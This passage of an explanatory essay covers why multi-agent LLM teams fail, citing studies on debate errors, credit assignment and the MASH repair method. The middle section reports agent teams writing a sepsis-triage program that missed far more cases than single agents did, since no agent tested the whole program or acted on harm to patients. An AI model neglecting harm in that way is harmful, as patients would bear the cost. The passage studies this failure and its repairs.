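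Rearranging a team does not always help. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared successful and failed debates among agents. Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of each group. Agents failed to recover from an error in 94% of the failed debates and 37% of the successful ones. A difference in recovery is hardly surprising, since a debate that ends with the right answer must have overcome any serious mistake.

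Increasing the team from three agents to seven, giving the agents explicit roles or adding a hierarchy did not significantly reduce the overall failure rate. Letting the agents look up documents cut it from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions. A link can only pass on information that some agent already has. The Extractor has the unit it used, so a better link solves the problem, but reconnecting the agents won't supply an answer that none of them has.

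### When nobody is responsible for the whole

Agents can also divide up a task and leave an important part unassigned. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that ran on the same model. In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

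The single agents gave more weight to safety. With Claude Mythos Preview, the single agent's programs caught about 59 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the team's did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two models.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, where agents in a team fail to prevent a harm that they would have prevented alone. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these three things less often than single agents. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety, but the difference shrank to 4 points in a regression that controlled for these behaviours.

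Scores for individual agents are of little use for this kind of failure. Every coder may complete its own module as instructed, and if a developer replaces one coder with a better one, the team may still have no agent that tests the whole program.

The experiments with repairs support this explanation more directly than the regression does. In the most reliable repair, the project manager wrote a document of safety requirements for the whole team and made one coder the safety lead, with permission to change any file. This brought the teams up to the level of the single agents with all five models. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap, and neither did having the agents review each other's work. The safety lead also gets its role from a prompt, but the important part of that prompt is how it divides responsibility within the team.

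The explanation fits less well in a second task, where the agents wrote a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. The gap there was between 3 and 17 points, and the three behaviours consistently explained part of it for only one model. All the models were versions of Claude, so other companies' models may behave differently.

### Adding links to the list

A defender of credit assignment can reply that the mathematics doesn't require the units to be agents. A developer can also treat a link between agents as a unit, change it, and measure its leave-one-out score or Shapley value in the same way.

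In the units example, the change to each agent could be an instruction always to use metric. If only the agents are on the list, their Shapley values are 0.08 for the Extractor and 0.18 for the Calculator, as before. If the developer adds the rule about units as a third item, the rule receives about 0.137, the Calculator 0.087 and the Extractor 0.037. The rule receives the largest share because it is the only repair that works alone. Each agent's share falls by more than half, although neither agent's behaviour has changed. An agent's share of the blame therefore depends on which other repairs are on the list.

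*Multi-Agent Harness Optimization Across Node, Edge, and Graph* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents MASH, a method that automates part of the search for such repairs. MASH keeps the models, the agents' basic roles and the connections fixed. It changes the rules for how individual agents act, how they exchange information and how the whole group coordinates.

For each failed decision, a language model records what information the decision required, what it received and what was missing. The model then works backwards through the trace to find where the gap first appeared. In one example, an agent leaves out the year of a revenue figure, and another agent later compares that figure with one from a different year. In the units example, this procedure could lead straight to the missing unit, because it starts from what the Calculator needed to know.

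MASH then proposes new rules and gives each a leave-one-out score by running the team on the same tasks with and without it. Rules that help enough on a few tasks go on to a larger and more varied set. On average, the method reduced failures within individual agents by 7.7%, failures in exchanges between agents by 25.5% and failures of group coordination by 29.1%. These results show that a search that includes links can find useful repairs, though they don't show which kind of failure is most common.

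Automation adds to the list but does not complete it. Qi and colleagues observe that most existing teams cannot change their own structure in response to a correct diagnosis. MASH can change rules in this way, but it keeps the connections between agents fixed, so it could not have found the rearrangement that rescued failed runs in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.
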